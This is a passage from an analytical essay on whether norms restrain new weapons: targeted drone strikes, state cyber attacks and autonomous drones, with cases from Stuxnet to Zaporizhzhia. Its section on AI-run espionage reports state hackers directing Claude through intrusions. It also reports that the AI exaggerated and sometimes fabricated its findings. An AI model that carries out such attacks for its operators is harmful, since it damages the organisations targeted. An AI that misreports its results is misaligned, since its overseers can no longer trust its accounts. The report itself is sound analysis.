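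The case against a new norm is stronger at the international level. Brennan said in 2011 that more and more allies accepted a broader idea of imminence, but Michael Hayden, who had run the CIA under Bush, said "there isn't a government on the planet that agrees with our legal rationale" except Afghanistan's and maybe Israel's. Hayden had helped to run the programme and had no obvious reason to understate support for it. Bode names only eight states that seem to carry out targeted killings regularly: Iran, Israel, Libya, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. She regards the rule against assassination as disputed but not replaced.

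Most other governments have said nothing about these strikes. Some international lawyers read this silence as tacit consent, while others reply that silence cannot prove that the law has changed. The second argument is particularly strong here because until 2010 the United States had not published a legal justification that other governments could accept or reject. Governments may also have kept quiet because they needed American help. Bode thinks the silence only adds to the uncertainty. Even if silence is not consent, it can encourage others to copy the strikes.

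Any acceptance of these strikes seems limited to those against terrorists and other armed groups. In 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, and the killing was far more controversial than those of al-Qaeda commanders. Bode also doubts that the United States and Israel would accept a general right to kill in this way, since other states could then claim it too.

### How armed drones spread

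Armed drones have spread much further than the legal argument. Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016) counted at least ten countries that owned them that February. Drone Wars' *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) listed 26 that May, of which 11 had carried out strikes across borders and nine had done so at home. By November 2026 the group's list had grown to 54 states, about twenty of which had reportedly carried out strikes. The list covers only large, reusable drones like the American Reaper. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed military drones, presumably because it includes smaller types.

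Turkey accounts for much of the growth. Since the start of 2021 it has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones of this kind. According to Goxho (2026), who quotes a Malian officer praising the speed of Turkish deliveries, Turkey attaches no human rights conditions to its military sales in Africa. Countries may therefore have bought drones because they were available and useful, without taking any view of American policy.

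Some buyers seem to have copied the American method. Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) describes African governments imitating Western counterterrorism strikes, with many civilian deaths. France killed the al-Qaeda leader Abdelmalek Droukdal in Mali in June 2020, and its defence minister announced the killing. In February 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed Willy Ngoma, the spokesman of the rebel group M23. That June, a Moroccan drone killed a commander of the Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara.

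Most recent drone strikes look different from targeted killings. Goxho reports 484 strikes in 13 African countries in 2024, mostly in Sudan and the Sahel, and describes how the war in Ukraine turned drones from a means of killing selected people into something armies use up like artillery shells. A government that bombs rebels on its own territory does not need the "unwilling or unable" argument, but it may still benefit from drones having become ordinary. In Ethiopia's Amhara region, more than 70 government strikes have killed at least 669 people since 2023. UN bodies have condemned Ethiopian strikes, but Western governments have said little, which Goxho attributes to their view of Ethiopia as a source of regional stability. This political reason for silence does not show whether they think the strikes are lawful. No binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones, according to the Stockholm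 research institute SIPRI.

Strikes across borders are a better test of whether the American justification has spread, and governments accused of them still sometimes choose to deny them. In October 2026 Niger accused Chad of a drone attack on Nigerien territory. Chad denied carrying out the attack and did not claim a right to strike armed groups there.

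## Cyber attacks from Stuxnet to AI-run operations

A cyber attack can be harder to notice than a deadly drone strike. Its victims may take months to discover it and may never learn for certain who was responsible. Governments distinguish attacks, which damage or disrupt computers and the machines they control, from espionage, which copies information. States have always spied on each other and mostly tolerate it, so debate about cyber norms has largely concerned attacks.

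### Stuxnet

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm, or self-spreading program, that had reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some failed, while operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The worm spread to about 100,000 computers but did little harm elsewhere, because its makers had designed it to act only on equipment like that at Natanz.

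Stuxnet was the first publicly known cyber attack by a state to destroy industrial equipment. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were behind it, but neither government has formally admitted it. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) attributes the American silence partly to fear of setting a precedent, since the United States might be particularly vulnerable to similar attacks. If so, this is another case of a government worrying about what others will do later. But intelligence agencies rarely discuss their operations anyway, so the silence is weak evidence of that fear.

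Other governments said little. Nobody had died, Iran played down the damage, and the UN Security Council had already ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. The Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, is a NATO-funded study in which lawyers examined how international law applies to cyber war. It concluded that Stuxnet had been a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids, but governments did not take up the point.

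In August 2012 a virus called Shamoon wiped data at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Finnemore and Hollis report that it hit some 35,000 computers, nearly three-quarters of the company's total, and affected hard drive prices worldwide. American officials suspected Iran. According to a leaked US National Security Agency memo, Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack that April, and Iran had shown it could learn from what others did. This is fairly good evidence of copying, although Iran seems to have copied the attack on its oil industry more than Stuxnet. Iran did not cite either attack as a justification.

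### Power cuts and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, causing the first known blackout from a cyber attack. Engineers restored power within about six hours by operating switches by hand. Ukraine blamed Russia at once. The United States sent experts to help and published a technical warning that did not name a culprit. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

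NotPetya did far more damage. In June 2017 hackers hid destructive code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims could not recover their data. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipper Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

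Eight months later the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyber attack in history and promised consequences. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, and the European Union did so in 2020. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and both blackouts. Russia denied responsibility.

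This was a much stronger response than the one to Stuxnet, but the governments that accused Russia did not say which rule of international law it had broken. In Stimmer's terms for justifications, they made a claim (Russia must stop) without settling on a frame. They may have wanted to keep their own options open. The sanctions were also small compared with the damage.

### Eleven voluntary norms

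Russia proposed a treaty on "information weapons" in 1998. Western governments doubted that it would work and suspected that Russia would use it to justify limits on political speech. They preferred voluntary norms, and in 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states agreed on eleven. According to Savage's *2015 GGE Norms*, the group included the United States, Russia, China and Israel.

Three of the norms set out what states should not do. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts. They should not damage another state's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. And they should not harm another country's computer emergency teams or use their own teams for attacks. The other eight ask states to:

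- cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and secure;
- consider all the relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of identifying the attacker;
- exchange information and help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist uses;
- respect human rights online;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond when another state under attack asks for help;
- keep supply chains secure and try to stop malicious tools from spreading;
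- encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

According to CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States got the norms it wanted on critical infrastructure. It had reason to want them if, as reported, it was partly behind Stuxnet, which had shown five years earlier what a cyber attack could do to a plant. Britain turned against aerial bombing in 1907 for a similar reason, because it had more to lose than its rivals.

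The norm on critical infrastructure is weaker than it first appears, and it is not a clear line like "no gas". It covers only intentional damage from acts that already violate a state's obligations under international law. The United Nations (2015) report describes its norms as voluntary and non-binding, and Finnemore and Hollis read them as norms for peacetime. The experts also did not agree on a list of critical infrastructure, so states can disagree about whether a target counts.

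The General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all states to be guided by it, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). The Assembly did so on 23 December 2015, the day of the first Ukrainian blackout. In June 2017 a new group of experts failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber attacks, and NotPetya struck within days. States have since reaffirmed the eleven norms, but cyber attacks on infrastructure have continued. In February 2022, an hour before invading Ukraine, Russia hacked and disabled a satellite network that Ukrainian forces relied on, which also cut off thousands of users elsewhere in Europe.

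Governments do sometimes invoke the norms. In 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on its government networks, and the White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm on critical infrastructure. Norms would begin to matter through accusations like this, in which an ally of the victim names the rule and the violator. But this is a single case, and Albania was a NATO member accusing a state that already had poor relations with the West.

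### How cyber norms form

Finnemore and Hollis would not have expected the 2015 text to change behaviour by itself. They criticise diplomats for treating norms as products, as if agreeing on the right words were enough. They argue that norms grow out of habit as well as advocacy. Their example of habit is a week-long meeting where nobody assigns seats, but by Friday people think of certain chairs as theirs. If nobody challenges repeated cyber attacks, governments may come to expect them in a similar way.

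Finnemore and Hollis's main example of a government interrupting such a habit is from May 2014, when the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. They think the aim was to stop a norm from forming that would let states steal secrets to benefit their companies. China rejected the charges and pointed to American spying on Chinese firms such as Huawei, but in September 2015 it agreed with the United States that neither would spy for commercial advantage. Britain and China made a similar agreement in October, and the G20 group of major economies endorsed the norm against such spying in November.

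Experts disagreed about whether China was sincere. Finnemore and Hollis reply that even insincere promises can be useful, because critics can hold a government to them. They cite the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union made human rights promises that activists later used against it. But those activists could usually tell who had broken a promise, which is often harder with cyber attacks.

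The political scientist Brian Mazanec was more pessimistic. In *The Evolution of Cyber War* (2015), he compared cyber weapons with chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons. He concluded that norms restraining a new weapon develop when powerful states think they serve their interests, and that the leading cyber powers saw too much advantage in keeping their options open. Events since then mostly support him. The nuclear norm only partly fits his theory, because the United States opposed it for years and came to observe it anyway. But opponents of nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and fallout, whereas cyber attacks have caused few injuries that campaigners could show to the public.

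### Doubts about the attacker

Inspectors can collect grenades and soil after a gas attack, but no international body investigates cyber attacks in this way. Skilled attackers can hide or make an attack seem to come from another country, and some governments work through criminals or activists. In 1998 American officials thought a foreign state had broken into military computers, but the intruders were three teenagers. Finnemore and Hollis point out that any accused government can claim somebody framed it. Russia denied organising the 2007 attack on Estonian websites, and North Korea later denied hacking Sony Pictures.

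These doubts weaken norms because states cannot condemn an attacker they have not identified. American prosecutors took nearly five years to charge anyone over the 2015 blackout, and by then few people outside Ukraine remembered it. A government can also endorse a norm at the UN while secretly breaking it, with little damage to its reputation. And if states hide what they do, others cannot tell which practices are normal, so they may assume that everyone is cheating.

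Doubtful attribution only partly explains why responses to cyber attacks have been mild. Investigators have become much better at tracing attacks, and by 2018 several governments were confident enough to blame Russia for NotPetya, but they did not impose penalties in proportion to the damage. War games suggest that people may respond mildly to cyber attacks even when they know who is responsible.

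### War games and surveys

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* examines six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In each, 150 to 200 American officials and experts responded to a crisis and could use any instrument of national power. In five of the six, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyber attack, and repeatedly said that cyber attacks might escalate, even to nuclear war.

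The players were equally reluctant to retaliate. The organisers told them who had attacked, and some of the simulated attacks did enormous damage in allied countries, but no American team responded. "This is cyber—it's different psychologically," one player said. Schneider suggests that Americans may hold back because they have other strong weapons and vulnerable networks, or because they have extended the nuclear taboo to cyber attacks. An attack on computers may also not provoke the same gut reaction as a physical one. In the one exception among the six games, a team leader who accepted high risks used cyber attacks early, so the restraint may depend heavily on who is in charge.

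A survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Schneider (2019) supports the third explanation. Slides from the research company NSI (2018) appear to describe its design, in which Americans each read one of nine scenarios about an attack on a US power plant. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the consequences ranged from economic harm to deaths. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack, even when it did the same harm, so they were not judging by consequences alone. This restraint may help prevent wars, but people who react less strongly to a weapon are also less likely to stigmatise it.

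Other researchers reached similar conclusions about escalation. The Monkey Cage (2018) describes games in which players usually tried military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. Players representing authoritarian governments used cyber measures 35% of the time, compared with 18% for those representing democracies. Jensen and Valeriano (2019) go further in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, arguing that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis by letting them respond without military force.

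A larger experiment, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), gives evidence against a taboo. It had 580 players in 115 teams, with each team acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon likely to disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them, and the rest learned both or neither. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

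Of the teams that had the weapon and no weakness, 45% used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. Among teams that had both the weapon and the weakness, the share was about half as large at first but reached 92% after the invasion. Fear of retaliation in kind seemed to restrain these teams only while the stakes were fairly low. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Many players thought it less escalatory than other attacks because it was covert.

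By contrast, no team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second. One player who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached" by teammates. All the teams that used nuclear weapons also had the cyber weapon, which seems to have made them overconfident. Some teams that feared for their own command system planned to let lower-ranking officers or automated systems launch nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a norm against attacking nuclear command systems would be hard to establish, partly because states could not check whether rivals were obeying it.

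The results conflict less than they seem to. The Naval War College players mostly waited until conventional fighting had begun, and most teams in the later experiment also used their cyber weapon after an invasion. The later players had also read that the weapon would probably work, and Schneider and colleagues had deliberately made it unrealistically powerful. People may be much more willing to use a cyber weapon when they are confident it will work, as respondents in *Atomic Aversion* were with nuclear strikes.

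For *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026), Booth and Reddie designed a game to measure whether threats work. Players chose an action, heard any threats from their opponents, and could then change their minds. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyber attacks about as often as planned conventional ones. But players made far fewer threats when they faced cyber attacks, and seemed resigned to them. This resembles normalization, although players may have thought the attacks too minor to justify a threat.

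### Norm, fear or limited usefulness

States have used cyber attacks to cut off power for a few hours, but not to destroy another country's grid. In wartime, much of the reason is that cyber attacks have limited use. They can take months to prepare, may fail if the target changes its software, and often do damage that engineers can repair. Since October 2022, Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations with missiles and drones, leaving millions of people without electricity. A government willing to do that is unlikely to refrain on principle from cyber attacks on the same power stations.

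Recent wars also show that armies do not need cyber attacks to open a campaign. Small Wars Journal (2026) finds that Russia used them before invading Ukraine, but Hamas began its cyber attacks twelve minutes into its assault on Israel in October 2023. Israel seems to have launched its first major cyber attack on Iran nearly a week after it started bombing the country in June 2025.

Fear of escalation probably matters more between powerful states at peace. The United States, Russia and China could do each other serious damage, and the war-game players constantly worried about escalation. A norm may also contribute, since governments deny attacking infrastructure and none openly claims a right to cause blackouts in peacetime. But denial also protects the attacker from sanctions and retaliation, so these denials are weaker evidence of a norm than Iraq's denials about using gas.

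Restraint based on a taboo should last even if cyber weapons become much more effective, but restraint based on the weapons' limits should not. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) similarly argues that circumstances have kept cyber conflict fairly stable, and that the same capabilities could invite war in a different situation. AI may change one of those circumstances by making attacks faster and cheaper to prepare.

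### AI-run espionage

In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and believes this was the first documented cyber attack carried out largely without human intervention at scale.

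People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to breaking in. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The AI exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them.

Stuxnet had already acted inside Natanz without an operator, but its makers had decided in advance what it would do. The AI agent worked out many of the steps itself during the operation. The 2015 norms concern what states damage and whom they help, and set no limit on how much of an operation states may leave to software.

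The norm on critical infrastructure also did not cover the campaign, because the group stole information and apparently destroyed nothing. The campaign may have broken China's 2015 promise on commercial espionage, but only if it was meant to help Chinese companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was. Anthropic, a private company, detected the campaign, banned the accounts, and informed the authorities and the victims. It also accused a foreign state without publishing the evidence that linked the group to China. China denied involvement, and a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify.

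Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same method had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. The clearest state case is a suspected Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers used AI at every stage. They stole designs from makers of drone components and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Microsoft had described part of the operation in July.

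The Russian group was probably not following a Chinese precedent. Similar tools were publicly available, and both groups may each have found that AI saved time. But within ten months, a method that Anthropic had presented as a first had become common, and governments had not agreed on any rule against it.

AI may also make attackers harder to identify. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic warns that this no longer works because individuals can now run attacks that once needed a skilled team. However, hackers who use a commercial AI model leave a record of their instructions with the company that runs it. Anthropic found both campaigns through such records, which it would not have had if the hackers had run an open model on their own computers.

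## Drones that select and attack targets without an operator

Software began taking over parts of the decision to fire weapons, starting with air defence, long before it took over work from skilled hackers in the cyber campaigns of 2025 and 2026. Since 2021, journalists and experts have described three drone attacks, one in Libya and two in Ukraine, as firsts because a machine may have picked the target. No government has admitted to carrying out any of them.

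### Air defence

A missile can reach a warship before the crew has time to discuss a response, so armed forces began automating their defences decades ago. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) reports that the American Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot missile can all, under set conditions, select targets and fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. SIPRI estimates that about 89 states operate air defence systems of some kind, according to Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021).

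In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) summarises her study with Tom Watts of 28 air defence systems. They argue that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced human control in particular situations, setting precedents for what governments accept as enough control.

Much of their evidence comes from failures. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq twice hit aircraft from their own side. The study also covers the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. The *Vincennes* supports the argument less well than some of the other cases, because its captain gave the order to fire and no machine chose the target. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents largely to software choices by procurement officials and contractors. The contractors who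 wrote the Patriot's software, for example, were badly out of touch with the soldiers who would use it. If that is right, a crew can keep the final decision and still have little real control over the outcome, which is close to Bode's point.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, mostly left these systems out. Bode and Huelss report that some government experts disputed whether "fully" autonomous weapons existed or ever would.

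Air defence is a limited precedent, though, because it mostly shoots at missiles and aircraft. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an August 2021 statement in which the ICRC told diplomats that armed forces used autonomous weapons mainly against certain military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. A government can accept a Patriot battery on those terms without agreeing to a small drone that searches for soldiers. But the ICRC also warned that armed forces were interested in using such weapons against more kinds of target, over larger areas and in cities.

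### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, went on the offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The panel said operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link.

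The passage takes up a few lines of a 548-page report. The panel wrote that ordinary armed drones "or" autonomous weapons had attacked the troops, without specifying which weapons hit which troops. It described how operators had programmed the Kargu-2, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 had flown without a link to its operator in this attack, or say that one had killed anyone. In an article that Rešlová reprints, James Vincent of The Verge took a phrase about "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops, but in the panel's text it seems to describe the losses of their Pantsir air defence systems.

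Experts read the same lines differently. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first people to write about them, thought they "heavily" implied an attack guided by machine learning. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 can work autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had done so in this case. He added that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

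UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concludes that it is impossible to say whether the drones used in the attack were autonomous weapons. They would meet most definitions if they could tell many kinds of target apart, as the manufacturer claims, but they were closer to heat-seeking missiles if they only locked onto moving objects in their video. Soldiers on the ground could not have told whether the drones were autonomous, because autonomous and piloted drones look the same.

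The passage reached a wide audience only at the end of May 2021, fourteen months after the offensive, through articles such as Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021). Turkey denied the claim. İsmail Demir, the head of its defence procurement agency, said Turkish forces followed a clear procedure for giving the final order and never attacked a target they had not fully identified, though he added that Turkey could field the technology if it wanted to, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, told reporters an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. But STM had advertised the drone's machine learning as a way to attack vehicles and people.

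Turkish officials did not defend autonomous attacks as legitimate, which suggests that they expected disapproval. They also had reason to be careful because the drones had reached Libya in breach of a UN arms embargo. The UN declined to comment on the panel's report and sent it to a sanctions committee, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treated the use of autonomous weapons as established and complained that states had not responded adequately. A government that wanted to condemn the attack would have had trouble specifying what it objected to, because there was so little evidence about what had happened.

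### Jamming and the "last mile"

Small attack drones normally send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. In Ukraine, these drones became more autonomous largely because the enemy can jam the signal. Pilots have also become prime targets. Both armies now use software for what soldiers call the "last mile". Once the pilot picks a target on the screen, the drone locks onto it and flies the final stretch by itself, even if the link fails. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) and Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), which both summarise New York Times reporting, describe the spread of such drones by January 2026.

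Because the pilot still chooses the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense. But there is no obvious point at which developers would stop adding autonomy. When a drone loses sight of a truck behind trees, it would be useful if the drone could find the truck again or attack another one nearby. Developers can add these abilities in software without visibly changing the drone.

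Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that armies write their rules for equipment that stays much the same after they buy it, but a drone can gain new abilities from an update a week later. He expects that commanders may soon regard removing people from the decision as a practical necessity and not wait for formal approval. Norms would then form without debate, as Bode and Huelss describe.

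Drones can withstand jamming without being autonomous. Some in Ukraine trail a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which lets the pilot steer until impact. Full autonomy also seems to have spread more slowly than many headlines suggested. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher in Washington who used to work in Ukraine's defence ministry, said in early 2025 that her military contacts felt very far from "real killer robots" (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). In spring 2026, *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) still described AI in Ukrainian weapons as in its infancy. It was most useful for recognising targets, such as a camouflaged tank that a pilot might miss.

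### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) described a test from two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", set to destroy anything they found in a given area.

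The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). People decided where and when to send the drones but did not choose or approve any of the targets. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and the testers concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

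Even on Kokhanovskyy's account, nobody watched the attack, and the testers inferred what the drones had done from what they found afterwards. They may well have been right, but Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so the soldiers could have died in some other way. No second witness or document has become public. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to.

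Kokhanovskyy's company may benefit from the attention, so his word alone is not strong evidence. His account is more credible because he was admitting, at a government event, to something that conflicts with his government's stated policy. The claim is also modest for someone selling a product, since the published accounts describe a single test, not regular use. He could speak only for his own company, so his account does not show what other Ukrainian developers have tried.

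News outlets treated the uncertainty differently. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reported that a weapons maker "claims" machines have already killed soldiers autonomously. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, although Kokhanovskyy was the original source of the claim. The article later added the qualifier "if true".

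Kokhanovskyy's quoted remarks describe how lethal the drones were and don't address whether the attack was justified. The law of war protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and nothing in his description suggests that the drones tried to recognise them. One academic who spoke to New Scientist called the news horrendous and an assault on human dignity. Another inferred that the test had shown that drones fight better with people in charge. That would explain why the test was a one-off, but the official ban would also explain it.

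### What Ukraine says it allows

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported UN resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force. Accounts of its domestic rule differ. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but that would rule out the last-mile guidance its forces widely use. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on drones that choose human targets by themselves in the final stage, which fits Ukrainian practice better. Other officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event said the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rules.

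While he was Ukraine's defence minister, in the first half of 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov told Kramer that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and argued that countries that have them will be safe. He was drawing on the history of nuclear deterrence but left out the taboo against using nuclear weapons. At the time, he described machines that make lethal decisions as something for the future. At the end of July, after President Volodymyr Zelensky had fired him, he said that Ukraine had already used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link. The drone was not yet in mass production, according to Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*.

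The Crimean strikes may not have broken the ban if the drones attacked only equipment, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) found no reports of deaths from the strikes. In the spring, Fedorov's aides said the technology focused mostly on recognising military equipment, not soldiers. But the ministry has given companies from allied countries access to battlefield data for training AI models, and its library of more than five million annotated videos includes footage of people running or hiding as drones close in.

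Fedorov argues that robots should do the fighting wherever possible because this saves Ukrainian soldiers. Bode and Huelss predicted this shift from military usefulness to moral approval. It is less clear whether the public agrees, because a July poll found that 72% of Ukrainians opposed his dismissal but did not ask about autonomous weapons. In October, Ukrainian military officials were still saying that people make the decisions about lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). Ukraine's official statements therefore still follow the norm of human control, although Fedorov, a former minister, talks freely about testing its limits.

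### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, in May 2026. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a gas station there. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Seven weeks later, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that no pilot had been flying the drone.

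Kramer's sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. One reason they gave, according to Meduza, was that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. They also said the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. They said its data was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code for recognising targets such as propane tanks.

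The code is the most important part of this evidence, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need an antenna either, and terrain images only help with navigation. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but nobody outside Ukraine seems to have checked the code. Meduza points out that the article does not show the drone that killed the three civilians; reporters saw the wreckage of two others. The evidence is still much better than for Libya or Bakhmut, because investigators had physical objects to examine and Nvidia, which had no reason to help Ukraine's case, identified the main component.

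Accounts differ on what the operators decided beforehand. According to Kramer, they programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where it chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The Daily Wire's *Drone Guided Fully by AI Kills Three Civilians* describes operators entering a "generalized target", which the AI then refines. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

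The disagreement is partly about what counts as the target. The drone meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if the target was a particular propane tank, because the drone chose which tank to hit. If the target was the gas station, people chose it and the drone only worked out where to hit it. The evidence supports Kramer's version, in which people picked the site and left the software to choose what to hit there. Nobody has shown that the drone roamed the city looking for any propane tank, which would have given people much less control.

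On any of these accounts, the three people died because the drone flew badly, not because it selected them as targets. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and tanks at gas stations, as well as at military recruitment centres, so people had probably already decided to attack a civilian site. The case is therefore a poor example for campaigners who want to show what happens when a machine selects its victims. It better illustrates another worry, that nobody could call off the attack once the drone went wrong.

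Some experts draw the opposite lesson and argue that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because a drone that can recognize its target is safer than an unguided shell. That depends on how accurately the drone recognizes targets. Kallenborn worried that the Kargu-2's image recognition could mistake a child for a soldier, whereas older weapons like the Harpy respond to radar signals and so would not make that mistake.

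Russia had not publicly acknowledged the attack by late August, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), so it had offered no justification. Nvidia said it made the computer for students, developers and startups, did not sell it in Russia, and could not track it after sale. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, called the drones a risk for the whole world, although Ukraine was running similar tests in Crimea.

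### Disputed firsts

By the summer of 2026, several attacks could be considered the first by an autonomous weapon. In 2021 Axios wrote that the attack in Libya, if confirmed, was probably the first known case of an autonomous weapon using machine learning to kill. In 2026 New Scientist called the Bakhmut test the first such case instead. Mako also says the test, if it happened, was the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people, but this overlooks what the UN panel reported in 2021.

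The claim about Zaporizhzhia became broader as it was repeated. Bondar cautiously described it as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system caused civilian deaths. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop". Taken literally, that cannot be right, because landmines also kill without a human in the loop.

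Which case counts as the first depends mostly on the definition. If the definition covers any machine that attacks without further human action, the first case dates back decades, to the Harpy or even the landmine. If the weapon must use machine learning to pick out people, Bakhmut is the clearest reported case, but it has only one source. The Zaporizhzhia case has the best physical evidence, but that drone was searching for propane tanks rather than people.

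This uncertainty makes it hard for governments to cite any of the attacks as a precedent. Turkey denies that its forces made such an attack, Ukraine has confirmed nothing about Bakhmut, and Russia has said nothing about Zaporizhzhia. None of the three has claimed a right to let machines choose human targets. A state that wanted to defend that practice could more easily cite air defence systems, which governments have openly operated for decades.

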